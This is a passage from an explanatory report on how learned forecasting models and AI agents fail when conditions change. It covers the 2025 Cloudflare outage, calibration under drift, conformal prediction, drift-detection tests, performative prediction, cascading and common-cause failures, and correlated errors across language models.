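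Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to a change in database permissions, which its engineers made at 11:05 UTC so that users could see more of the database's tables. The query that builds the feature file retrieved a list of columns without specifying which part of the database to look in. This had made no difference before, but after the change the query also returned the columns of the underlying tables, which filled the file with duplicates. The model normally used about 60 features, and the new file exceeded the maximum of 200 for which the software had reserved memory.

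Some customers were using a newer version of Cloudflare's proxy, the software that handles requests, which crashed and returned error pages that made the fault obvious. Others were using an older version, which kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Those who didn't use the score noticed nothing, but those who used it to block bots turned away large numbers of real visitors, because zero looked like an ordinary score and their rules acted on it without review.

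Finding the cause was difficult because the fault came and went. Engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on outside monitoring, reports that the same test could succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. Cloudflare's staff at first suspected an attack. The company's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, had also gone down by coincidence.

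At 14:24 engineers stopped the system from producing new files, then restored an earlier one. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all services had recovered by 17:06.

A fault in the data pipeline that fed the model caused its scores to be missing or meaningless; the model itself had not misjudged anything. A list of handwritten rules could have failed in the same way, so the outage is weak evidence of how a learned model behaves in unfamiliar conditions. It does show that frequent automatic updates, which keep a model from becoming stale, can also deliver an incorrect file to every machine at once. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published that December, acknowledges that such configuration changes reached the whole network within seconds, without the staged tests the company already required for new software.

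### When to go back to an earlier version

Cloudflare fixed its fault by restoring an old file, although applying an old plan was part of Amazon's fault. Reverting to an earlier version removes the excess error caused by the new version being incorrect, but accepts the excess error caused by the old version being stale. This was an easy choice for Cloudflare because an earlier feature file might miss some of the newest bots, but the alternative was a proxy that crashed.

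An outdated address list is riskier because it can direct traffic to machines that have since failed or left service. AWS does not estimate how much harm the old plan would have done if it had stayed in place. The directory was emptied because an old plan was still in force and the clean-up program was designed on the assumption that plans that old were no longer in use.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), a follow-up to the plan, makes restoring old data a general policy, called "fail stale". If software cannot read a new configuration, it keeps the last one that worked. If there is none, it lets traffic through with reduced protection or stops it, whichever does less harm. Cloudflare also now releases most configuration changes in stages and automatically reverses those that cause problems.

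The policy would have contained the November failure, because a file that breaks a size limit is easy to recognise. A file with 150 features, most of them duplicates, would have stayed under the limit, so software that keeps the old version only when the new one is unreadable would have accepted it. The file might then have harmed the scores without causing a crash. Staged release could still catch such a file if engineers monitored the scores as well as the error rate.

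Restoring an old model also becomes riskier as that model ages. Suppose the utility in the invented example replaces its stale forecaster with a new one that has a fault and an average error of 4%. Someone discovers the fault and restores the old model. The average error rises to 6%, and the shortfall grows from 1.2 GW, which the reserve could cover, to 1.8 GW, which it cannot. The old model was reliable for years, but on a grid without the data centres.

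### Failures that are both at once

Cloudflare's feature file was incorrect from the moment the query produced it, but the query was stale because new permissions had made false its old assumption about which tables a user could see. At Amazon, the plan and the check were stale, while the design was incorrect from the beginning, since a single check at the start could not guarantee that a plan would still be the newest when a slow process finished. The flaw did no harm as long as updates were quick. "Incorrect" and "stale" therefore describe individual components better than whole outages, and investigators may need to fix components of both kinds. The losses of the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 and of the property company Zillow in 2021 raise similar questions of classification.

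Long-range forecasts of data centre demand can also be both incorrect and stale. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) notes that developers may propose the same project in several places while they look for a grid connection. A forecaster who counts every proposal overstates demand from the start. Even a forecast that avoids double counting can soon become stale, because demand depends on new chips, new AI models, supply shortages and government policy, none of which traditional forecasting models include.

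Demand forecasts failed for several reasons during Winter Storm Elliott, which brought extreme cold to much of the United States in December 2022. MRO's *Winter Storm Elliott report highlights reliability impact*, a regional reliability body's summary of the official inquiry, puts the average error of short-term demand forecasts for 23 and 24 December at just under 10%. Most were too low. Power Magazine reports that one operator's day-ahead forecast for the 23rd was 11.6% below actual demand. On the invented 30 GW grid, a 10% miss would be 3 GW, more than twice the reserve.

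MRO lists three causes. The weather forecasts were inaccurate, so the models had incorrect inputs. Consumers had changed their behaviour, which made the models stale. The models also had no past data on such cold during a holiday weekend to learn from. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, had a 9% error in its forecast of peak demand, and a spokesperson told S&P Global that the operator lacked adequate data on extreme wind chill.

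The bad forecasts were only one cause of the emergency. Freezing weather and fuel problems also put many power stations out of action. MRO does not say which of the forecasting models were learned from data, but all three causes of the forecast errors would affect a neural network too. Retraining it on records from December 2022 would give it more data on extreme cold and on how people now use electricity, but it would still forecast badly if given the wrong temperature.

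## Why models stay confident when conditions change

Most models remain confident even when changed conditions make them less accurate. They calculate confidence from the current input and the numbers they learned in training, without comparing the present with the training data. If demand on cold Tuesday evenings in past winters was predictable to within 1 gigawatt (GW), a model trained on those winters will give the same margin next winter, even if several data centres have connected to the grid since then. A drop in confidence would reduce the harm, because a grid operator who saw it could hold more generation in reserve.

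### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model classifies each reading from a substation as normal or faulty, with either 90% or 60% confidence. A contractor then replaces the sensors with a type that behaves slightly differently.

| Stated confidence | Answers each month | Correct in May | Correct in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 88 | 70 |
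| 60% | 100 | 63 | 52 |

The average stated confidence is 75% in both months, but accuracy falls from 75.5% in May to 61% in June. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size, rises from 2.5 percentage points to 14. Software that acts without human review whenever confidence reaches 90% would act equally often in both months, but it would be wrong 30 times in June, compared with 12 in May.

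A model can be well calibrated without being useful. For example, a model that predicts the fleet's average failure rate for every transformer can be perfectly calibrated, but engineers cannot use it to decide which transformer to inspect.

Forecasts of a quantity such as demand usually express confidence as an interval. A 90% interval should contain the outcome 90% of the time, and its coverage is the share of outcomes it actually contains. On the invented 30 GW grid, the forecaster at first missed by 0.45 GW on average. If its errors followed a bell curve, a 90% interval would reach about 0.93 GW either side of the forecast. Once the data centres had made the forecasts 1.8 GW too low, the control room would still see a margin of 0.93 GW, but coverage would have fallen to about 6%, assuming the spread of the errors had not changed.

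### Certainty far from the training data

Confidence can even rise as inputs become less familiar. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for a very common kind of classifier, built from components called ReLUs. A ReLU passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network of ReLUs divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the score for every class is a straight-line function of the input. An input that keeps moving outwards in one direction eventually enters a region that continues forever in that direction. From there on, each class's score changes steadily with distance, almost always at a different rate from the others.

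The network turns scores into probabilities using a formula called softmax, which depends only on the gaps between the scores. If the scores for two classes, "line healthy" and "line overloaded", start equal and move apart by 0.2 for each unit the input moves, the gap after 10 units is 2 and the leading class gets a probability of 88%. After 30 units it gets 99.8%, and after 50 more than 99.99%, even though the training data has no examples near there.

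Engineers often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one fixed number. Dividing by 2 only doubles the distance at which the network reaches a given certainty, so the network is still overconfident farther out. Hein and colleagues proved that networks whose scores depend on closeness to the training examples give nearly equal probabilities to every class far from those examples. The false certainty therefore comes from the usual network design and is not inevitable in models that learn from data.

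The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, which excludes pixel values and readings from a meter with a fixed range. It also concerns inputs extremely far from the training data, whereas a grid with a few new data centres differs only slightly from the old one.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured the effect of milder changes by applying 16 kinds of distortion, such as blurring, to test images at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling, which engineers tune on data held back from training, worked well on undistorted images, but its calibration error was significantly higher on heavily distorted ones. Ensembles, which average the predictions of networks trained separately from different random starting points, did best under strong distortion. Five networks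 gave most of the benefit, and a single larger network did not match them.

### Recent tests of forecasting models

Both of those results concern classifiers from before 2020. Since then, developers have built forecasting models that train on a wide variety of time series and can predict new series without further training. Some of these models are badly calibrated even without an obvious change in conditions. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tests 14 of them on 55 combinations of dataset and sampling frequency. The worst model, Sundial, gave 80% intervals that contained only 40% of outcomes.

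Good average calibration can also hide errors that cancel out. The model Moirai-Small looked well calibrated on average on hourly air pollution data. But when it predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10th-percentile forecast, instead of the expected 10%.

The same experiments contain indirect evidence about drift. The researchers used a small share of each dataset to correct the models' stated probabilities. When they used the earliest 20% of the forecasts, the correction removed 37% of the average calibration error in later ones. When they chose forecasts at random from the whole period, the correction removed 67%. They did not design the experiment to measure drift, but the difference suggests that a correction based on past forecasts becomes less effective over time.

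Road traffic provides a more direct test. *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests three forecasting models on speed records from Californian motorways. When traffic flowed freely, the models' 90% intervals contained about 90% of the speeds. In the periods between free flow and congestion, that share fell as low as 54.9% for forecasts an hour ahead. Traffic in these periods either keeps moving at about 65 miles per hour or slows to about 15, but the models centred their intervals between the two, on speeds that rarely last. The researchers chose the sensors most prone to congestion, so coverage on an average road would be higher. Electricity prices also switch between ordinary levels and spikes, and Wang and colleagues suggest testing price forecasts in the same way.

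Other results are more favourable. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found five of the new models consistently better calibrated than two established ones across six datasets. In *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026), an ordinary deep-learning model was overconfident about solar, wind and demand, while outcomes matched the stated probabilities of Chronos, one of the new models, much more closely. That comparison used sites the models had already seen, so it does not address the concern in *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026), which cites earlier work showing that the calibration of demand forecasts deteriorates severely in extreme weather.

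Google's TimesFM-3 handled even an abrupt change in a simulation. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) reports that the model's 80% intervals contained 82.8% to 88.9% of outcomes. The intervals from older statistical methods contained at least 96.6%, but were about twice as wide. The change had inflated the older methods' variance estimates, so it must already have been in the data they used. The test therefore measured how well models forecast once a change is in their data, which is easier than forecasting through one that has just begun. Across all the simulated series and lengths, TimesFM-3's intervals contained 58.3% to 92.1% of outcomes.

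### Language models and agents

When a language model states its confidence as a number, it generates that number as text, like the rest of its answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that models learn how people express confidence, not how often their own answers are right. Measurements in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) partly support this. Before models were trained to predict their own accuracy, their stated confidence had almost no correlation with it (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, but this figure came from the models' internal activity instead of their words, so training may not account for the whole improvement.

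High confidence also accompanies fabricated answers, or hallucinations. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares a model's confidence before and after it reasons about a question. Hallucinations had the highest average confidence of any type of error, both before reasoning (0.837) and after (0.758). Reasoning failures had the lowest. A low score may therefore be a useful warning that a problem is hard, but a high score does little to rule out fabrication.

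An agent that acts on a network or a grid needs to notice when its surroundings change. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) tests agents in simulated environments whose rules change partway through. In 36.3% of the eligible episodes, the agents gave identical assessments before and after the change. The figure was 65.6% for GPT-6-Luna and 54.2% for Qwen3.8-27B.

Agents often fail to adapt even when they see evidence that conditions have changed. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took command-line tasks that agents could solve and changed one thing the solution relied on, such as a tool's location. They checked that the task was still solvable. The agents frequently came across signs of the change but did not work out its cause or revise their approach. *STT-Arena* (2026) describes agents that repeat the old plan with nearly the same commands instead of checking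 the current state first.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes an agent that keeps writing queries for a database's old layout after someone renames the columns. Some queries fail, but others return wrong results without any error, as Cloudflare's outdated query did. This is more dangerous than a repeated error message, which an engineer can at least notice. Researchers design the changes in benchmarks to make agents fail, so benchmark failure rates do not measure how often this happens to agents in service.

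### Demand forecasts during the 2020 lockdowns

The published errors of the French forecasting models that failed in spring 2020 show how much each kind of adaptation helped. Obst and colleagues trained their models on data up to August 2019 and split the test period at the start of the lockdown and again a month later.

| Model | Sept 2019 to mid-March 2020 | First month of lockdown | Mid-April to early June |
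|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Slowly adjusting | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Faster adjusting | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Faster adjusting, given the lockdown date | same as above | 2.73% | 1.62% |

Adaptation alone did not guarantee quick recovery. The slowly adjusting model gave similar weight to new and old observations, and in the first month it performed barely better than a model that never changed.

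Although the standard model received the previous day's demand as an input, it kept making the same mistake because it had also learned how demand usually changes from one day of the week to the next. Demand normally jumps on a Monday, and the model kept forecasting that jump even after every day had come to resemble a Saturday.

The model in Obst and colleagues' study treated leftover errors as random noise with constant variance, so an interval based on that assumption would have stayed the same width throughout. Before the lockdown, the model's typical error (root mean square) was 1,085 megawatts (MW), which gives a 90% interval of about 1,785 MW either side of the forecast if the errors follow a bell curve. In the first month of lockdown, the typical error was 2,961 MW, and an interval of the old width would have contained fewer than half the outcomes. This calculation is rough because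 the study published errors and not intervals, but it shows how a model can become much less accurate while its stated margin stays the same.

Data from Italy's earlier lockdown improved forecasts of French electricity demand only briefly. On the first two days, a French model adjusted with Italian data had a typical error of 1,984 MW, compared with 3,005 MW for the standard model. From mid-April, its average error was 6.09%, nearly twice the standard model's, because Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand.

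Models trained on lockdown data could make the opposite mistake and predict too little demand. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) tested year-long forecasts for France and Germany. In spring 2020, the models treated the low demand as the new normal level, so their forecasts were too low for much of the following year.

*Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) reports that data on people's movements reduced forecast errors during lockdown by roughly 25–40%, or 2–4 percentage points. Unlike temperature and the calendar, movement data reflected office closures.

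### How soon a test can detect a change

Engineers who cannot rely on a model's confidence can test separately for drift, for example by comparing recent inputs with the training data. This comparison doesn't require knowing whether the model's predictions were right, so it can raise an alarm before the model makes a serious mistake. But it only detects changes in measured quantities. When electricity demand dropped in March 2020, a test on temperature and date would have found nothing unusual. Testing the previous day's demand could have revealed the drop, but only after the forecasts had begun to fail.

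Another approach tests the model's errors, which reveal a changed relation between inputs and outcomes even if the inputs look normal. The cumulative-sum test is a standard example. It keeps a running total S, which starts at zero, and updates it after each outcome:

new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + z − k)

Here z is how many standard deviations the latest error is above the model's usual average error. Subtracting the allowance k each time keeps ordinary errors from building up. The test raises an alarm when the total S reaches a threshold h. A second total, with the sign of z reversed, detects errors in the other direction.

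Suppose k is 0.5 and h is 4. In normal conditions z averages zero, so S tends to fall by 0.5 per reading and stays close to zero. If conditions change and the average error moves by one standard deviation, S rises by about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per reading and reaches 4 after about 8 readings. If outcomes arrive hourly and the controller acts every five minutes, the controller takes about 96 actions using a stale model before the alarm.

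| Shift in average error | Average rise in S per reading | Hourly readings until alarm | Actions before alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 standard deviations | 0.25 | about 16 | about 192 |
| 1 | 0.5 | about 8 | about 96 |
| 2 | 1.5 | about 3 | about 36 |
| 3 | 2.5 | about 2 | about 24 |

These are averages, and an alarm can come earlier or later by chance. Large shifts trigger an alarm soonest, but each action taken before it is also further from correct. A faster test can't remove the wait for outcomes. If a model predicts which transformers will fail within a month, each outcome takes a month to arrive, so the same eight readings take at least eight months.

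A test can miss gradual drift entirely if it keeps updating its baseline for normal error. Each week's errors then look like the previous week's, even if they have doubled in a year. Engineers can avoid this by comparing errors with those from a fixed period soon after release.

Another approach is to run several models and watch for disagreement. Models trained on the same data tend to agree where the data were plentiful and differ elsewhere. This check is as fast as a test on inputs. However, models with the same history can share a mistake. When the French lockdown began, all of Obst and colleagues' models tended to overestimate demand, so agreement among them would have been falsely reassuring.

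Obst and colleagues then added a model that treated every day as a Saturday. It performed poorly on its own, with an error of 6.09% in the first month, but it forecast too little demand where the others forecast too much. Including it in a weighted combination of all the models reduced the combined error from 3.01% to 2.54%. Disagreement between models is most informative when they are based on different assumptions, but in this case someone had to think of the right assumption after the change.

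### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction puts an interval around any model's forecast, with a guaranteed chance of containing the true value. In the simplest version, an engineer collects 99 past errors, ignores their signs, sorts them by size and uses the 90th smallest as the margin on either side of the next forecast. If the next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the order, it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th. A poor model gets wide intervals, but under the same condition they are just as likely to contain the true value.

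The argument depends on the errors being exchangeable, which means they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Drift breaks this condition. After a harmful change, new errors tend to be among the largest, so more than 10% of them exceed the margin. In a simulation in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025), a sudden shift in the average reduced the coverage of standard 90% intervals to about 84%.

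Australia's electricity market began settling trades every five minutes on 1 October 2021, a date everyone in the market knew in advance. *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration* (Li, 2026) calculated a 90% prediction interval from forecast errors before that date and left it unchanged afterwards. Over the next 400 days, the interval contained only 51.5% of outcomes.

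*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduces a version that widens the interval after every miss and narrows it slightly after every success. In one common form, the margin grows by 0.9 times a step size after a miss and shrinks by 0.1 times the step size after a success. With a step of 0.1 GW, a miss adds 0.09 GW and a success removes 0.01 GW. The margin is steady only when there is one miss for every nine successes, which is 90% coverage. The method works without any assumption about how the data change.

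The guarantee applies to the long-run average. For errors of limited size, Li bounds the gap between the share of misses and the target. If no error on the invented grid can exceed 5 GW and the step is 0.1 GW, the share of misses over M forecasts is within 51/M of the 10% target. With hourly forecasts, guaranteeing a share within one percentage point of the target takes 5,100 hours, or about seven months.

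Recovery from a sudden change also takes time. If all the data centres had connected to the invented grid at once, the margin would have had to grow from 0.93 GW to about 2.5 GW. At 0.09 GW per miss, that would take at least 18 hours, during which a system acting every five minutes would act 216 times. A larger step would speed up recovery but make the margin fluctuate more in quiet periods.

Average coverage also doesn't show when the misses occur. With a 90% target, a forecast can miss 72 of the 720 hours in a 30-day month. All 72 could fall between 5 and 8 p.m. on 24 evenings, when an operator most needs a reliable margin. In one of Li's simulations, the adaptive method's overall share of misses kept approaching its target, but at the 5,000th forecast the coverage of the next interval was still about 8 percentage points away from 90%.

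Calibrating each hour of the day separately may help, as *Adaptive Calibration of Day-Ahead Flexibility Reserve Requirements Under Distribution Shift* (2026) does in setting reserves from Texas grid data for 2024 and 2025. Each hour then has its own target but receives only one new outcome a day, so its margin has far less information to adapt with. Changing an interval's width also cannot fully correct for its being in the wrong place. In Wang and colleagues' traffic data, adaptive conformal prediction raised the lowest coverage only from 54.9% to 56.1%.

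### False alarms

A more sensitive test detects real changes sooner but causes more false alarms. Raising the cumulative-sum threshold from 4 to 8 makes false alarms rarer, but a one-standard-deviation shift then goes undetected for 16 hours and 192 actions, twice as long as before.

A false alarm rate that seems low for one test becomes a burden across a large organisation. If each test gives a false alarm once in 500 hours on average, a utility that monitors 200 forecasts will get about 10 false alarms a day. Staff who repeatedly investigate and find nothing may start to dismiss alarms, including real ones. Tests on inputs also raise alarms about harmless changes.

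Responding to a false alarm can also make a model worse. Li tested a method that discards all past errors on the date of an announced change and builds its prediction intervals from new ones. After a large simulated change, it did better than five adaptive methods. When nothing had changed, it had discarded useful data, and the coverage of its next interval was on average 3.6 percentage points from the target, compared with 1.7 for one of the adaptive methods. Li also studied nine real announcements from electricity markets and a central bank. Only Australia's change was large enough for a test on the available data to detect a benefit from restarting the adaptive method on the announced date.

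### Models that change their own data

The changes described so far happen independently of the model. But a model that controls something also influences the outcomes that engineers later use to judge and retrain it. *Performative Prediction* (2020) names this effect and points out that traffic forecasts change traffic and that share price forecasts lead to trades that move prices. Unless engineers account for the effect, it looks like drift with an external cause.

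Suppose a model correctly forecasts that a power line will overload at 6 p.m., and software prevents the overload by moving some of the load elsewhere. A test that compares forecasts with outcomes counts this forecast as an error, and several such cases can trigger a false alarm about the model's accuracy. Retraining on these records is worse, because the model learns that the conditions before 6 p.m. are safe. It may then stop forecasting the overload, and the software will stop preventing it.

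A wrong forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. If trading programs buy because a model predicts a higher price, their orders may raise the price and seem to confirm the prediction. The forecast errors then stay small, so a test that tracks them will not raise an alarm, however far the price has moved from what the asset is worth.

Frequent retraining is the usual response, and whether it helps depends on how strongly the world reacts to the model's predictions. In a hypothetical town, evening demand would be 3,200 MW if nobody intervened. Software asks customers to use less whenever the forecast exceeds 2,800 MW, and each evening's demand becomes the next day's forecast. If customers cut 0.5 MW for every megawatt above 2,800, a forecast of 3,200 MW leads to demand of 3,000 MW. Demand on the next three evenings is 3,100, 3,050 and 3,075 MW, and it gradually settles at about 3,067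 MW, where it matches the forecast. The model is then accurate for the conditions it creates. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this equilibrium as the aim of the research.

If customers instead cut 1.5 MW for every megawatt above 2,800, a forecast of 3,200 MW reduces demand to 2,600. The next day's forecast is then 2,600, so the software requests no cuts and demand returns to 3,200. The forecast and demand keep alternating between these two values, and the forecast is wrong by 600 MW every day. More data from the same arrangement will not end the cycle unless the model also accounts for the cuts the software requested.

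## How one error becomes a systemic failure

A wrong forecast usually costs a grid operator only some money, because reserves cover the gap. An error can grow into a systemic failure in two main ways. In a cascade, each failure helps cause the next, as when an overloaded power line disconnects and its load moves to neighbouring lines. In a common-cause failure, several components fail together because they share a model, an input, a setting or a supplier.

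Cascades and shared faults need different defences. Barriers between components can stop a cascade, but they don't protect twenty controllers that have all installed the same faulty model. Giving every controller a different model removes that danger, but the power lines they control can still overload one another.

### How a cascade grows

Suppose each failure causes r further failures on average. One initial failure then causes r more, those cause r × r, and so on. The expected total, including the first, is:

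1 + r + r² + r³ + ... = 1/(1 − r), for r below 1

The total is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. When r is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and the chain can continue until it reaches the whole system. Small changes in r matter most just below 1. Raising r by 0.09 increases the total from 2 to about 2.4 if r was 0.5, but from 10 to 100 if r was 0.9.

A long record of harmless faults is poor evidence that r, the average number of further failures each failure causes, is low. If r is 0.9 and the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, about 41% of chains end with the first failure, but a few very long chains raise the average to 10 failures per chain.

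The value of r also changes with conditions. Suppose three identical lines, each able to carry 500 megawatts, share the power flowing into a city. When the total flow is 900 megawatts, each line carries 300. If control software wrongly disconnects one, the other two carry 450 each and nothing else fails. When the total is 1,200 megawatts, each line carries 400, which is still safe, but the same mistake leaves the other two with 600 each, and both fail.

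*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) applies this reasoning to groups of AI agents that can pass a fault to one another, for instance through shared tools or passwords. Nagaraj and Lee work in the Federal Reserve System, but the monograph is preliminary and gives only their own views. In their model, r is the average number of other agents each agent can reach, multiplied by the chance that the fault passes to each one. If each agent reaches six others and the fault passes a quarter of the time, r is 1.5. The fault then either dies out early or spreads to about 58% of the agents, found by solving S = 1 − e^(−rS), where S is the share of agents reached.

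Two changes could limit outbreaks in the model. Dividing the agents into four isolated groups limits an outbreak that starts in one place to about 15% of all agents. Running the agents on different AI models may stop a fault in one from spreading to the next. If that reduces the chance of passing on the fault from 25% to 15%, r falls to 0.9 and large outbreaks disappear. But the calculation assumes random links between agents. Many real networks have hubs with far more links than average, which can make it easier for a fault to spread.

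### Tight coupling

The time between one failure and the next also affects r. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1984) describes tightly coupled systems, in which steps follow quickly and in a fixed order, with few spare supplies or substitutes and little time to pause. A loosely coupled process can wait while someone finds another way to do the job.

Suppose each failure on a grid would cause 1.2 others if nobody intervened, and operators have time to prevent half of them. Each failure then causes 0.6 others on average, and the average chain contains 2.5 failures. If events move too fast for the operators, each failure causes 1.2 others and the chain can keep growing. In the Iberian blackout of April 2025, power plants disconnected as voltage rose, which pushed the voltage higher, all within seconds.

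Automation can loosen or tighten the coupling between parts of a system. Software that sheds load a second after a power line fails may save the remaining lines, while a person would act too late. But the same speed lets a wrong action take effect and do damage before anyone notices. Whether faster control makes a cascade less likely therefore depends on how often the controller is right in the unusual conditions that follow a first failure. A learned model is likely to have the least training data for those conditions.

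### Networks that depend on each other

Power grids need communications to monitor and control their equipment, and communications need electricity. In 2010, Buldyrev and colleagues published a mathematical model in *Nature* of two networks that depend on each other in this way. In the model, every point in one network relies on a particular point in the other, and neither works without the other. A failed power station disables a communications node, which disables another power station, and so on.

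Dependence between two networks makes the pair much more fragile than either network alone. A single random network whose points have four links on average keeps a large connected part until random failures have removed about 75% of its points. If two such networks depend on each other fully, randomly removing about 39% of the points in one breaks up both. The collapse is also abrupt, so there may be little warning just before the threshold.

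*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, cites the Italian blackout of 2003 as a real example of cascading failure. The power failure spread to the communication system, which made the cascade worse. The dependence between the two networks would matter just as much if an AI system controlled the grid.

Real power grids and communication networks rarely depend on each other as completely as they do in the mathematical model. Telephone masts have batteries, and a power line keeps carrying current when its data link fails. The 39% figure is therefore not an estimate for any actual grid. AI could strengthen the dependence, though, if a utility moved a controller from a computer at the substation to a distant data centre. The controller would then need the network to work while a blackout was disrupting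 it.

### RAND's grid game

A different danger is that one controller makes a mistake too large for the others to correct. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) studied this using a simulated electricity market in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND.

The players are generators, which pay to produce power and choose how much to produce, and aggregators, which earn money from consumption and choose how much demand to take on for their customers. All of them suffer a large penalty when total supply and demand do not match. The measure of success is social welfare, which is essentially the benefits of consumption minus both the costs of production and this penalty.

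At each turn, the program picks one player at random to revise its choice, unless a simulated network fault has cut that player off. The player chooses partly at random but usually picks an option with a high payoff. The probability of each option is proportional to e^(T × payoff), so a higher T makes low-payoff choices rarer but still possible.

Tapia and colleagues represented AI as an advantage that some players had over others, and tested four advantages separately:

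- AI players could consider every possible action, while the rest considered only actions close to their current one.
- AI players got more frequent turns.
- AI players were half as likely to lose their network connection.
- AI players were more likely to pick the best option.

For each advantage, the team raised the number of AI players of each type from one to twelve and ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 turns. Only the wider range of actions caused problems. A few AI players with this advantage helped the market reach its best result faster, and it mostly stayed there. Adding more sped this up further, but more runs then fell into a much worse state. In the team's tests of the original game, in which every player could consider every action, no run that settled in this state recovered.

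The size of the mistakes explains this. A player limited to small changes can make only a small mistake, which the next few players can offset. An AI player occasionally picked a bad option from anywhere in its range, and the resulting imbalance was sometimes too large for the others to correct. Those players might be the wrong type, have too little room to adjust, or add mistakes of their own.

The paper lists three conditions for this result: AI players' actions are unconstrained, a large enough share of players use AI, and clearly inefficient choices have some chance of occurring. Limiting every player to small changes removed the first condition and kept the market stable, but welfare ended at about −970,000, compared with roughly −15,000 in the runs with few AI players and −4.5 million in the bad state. The paper suggests that allowing larger but still limited changes might do better.

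The game is weak evidence about real grids. It contains no learned model, and "AI" is only a label for a set of advantages. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier game they adapted, and their working paper has not been formally peer reviewed. They acknowledge that the game cannot represent overloaded lines or cascading failures, so its bad state is an inefficient market, not a blackout. The mechanism is still plausible, and it is a reason to limit how far a controller can move equipment in one step.

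### Common-cause failure

Suppose 20 controllers each give a wrong output in 1% of hours, and the grid can cope as long as fewer than ten are wrong at once. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least ten are wrong in a given hour is about 2 in 10^15, or roughly once in 70 billion years. If all 20 run the same model on the same data, they are all wrong together in 1% of hours, or about 88 hours a year. Each controller is equally reliable in both cases, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the difference.

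Now suppose that only a tenth of each controller's errors come from a shared source, such as a weather forecast they all use, and the rest are independent. The shared source makes all 20 wrong at once in 1 hour out of 1,000, or nearly nine hours a year. The independent errors add almost nothing to this. Making 90% of the errors independent reduces the danger only tenfold, while full independence would practically eliminate it. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor, and it can matter more than the error rate.

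A changed environment is a common cause too, as when the 2020 lockdown made all the French forecasting models overestimate demand at once.

When errors coincide, components also lose the backup they normally provide one another. Suppose each of 20 areas of a grid keeps 100 megawatts in reserve, and one area's demand forecast is 150 megawatts too low. That area can import the missing 50 megawatts from its neighbours. If all 20 forecasts are too low by the same amount, the grid is 1,000 megawatts short and no area has power to spare. A common-cause failure can therefore start a cascade on a grid that would have absorbed any one of the errors.

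### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Most measurements of shared errors come from language models answering test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on 14,042 questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, with more options per question, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

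Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, were more likely to make the same errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to almost every question that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues found no public statement that the two models were connected.

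Models are more likely to choose some wrong answers than others, which would raise agreement even between unrelated models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for this by estimating how likely the other models in its group of 38 were to choose each wrong answer. Pairs of models still tended to share more errors than these estimates predicted.

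They also looked for a way to find models that fail differently, by running two models' answers to open-ended questions through a file-compression program. If the answers compress much better together than separately, the models probably produce text in similar ways. On ten unrelated tests, the least similar pairs by this measure had about half as much excess agreement in their errors as the most similar pairs. Differences in what the answers meant did not predict this. An operator choosing a backup model might therefore learn more from comparing outputs than from the suppliers' names, though the link was modest and varied between tests.

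It makes no difference to an operator whether two controllers fail together because they are related or because the case is hard, so raw agreement is the more relevant figure. It also limits what a vote can achieve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 gave the right answer, but the vote could not identify which one.

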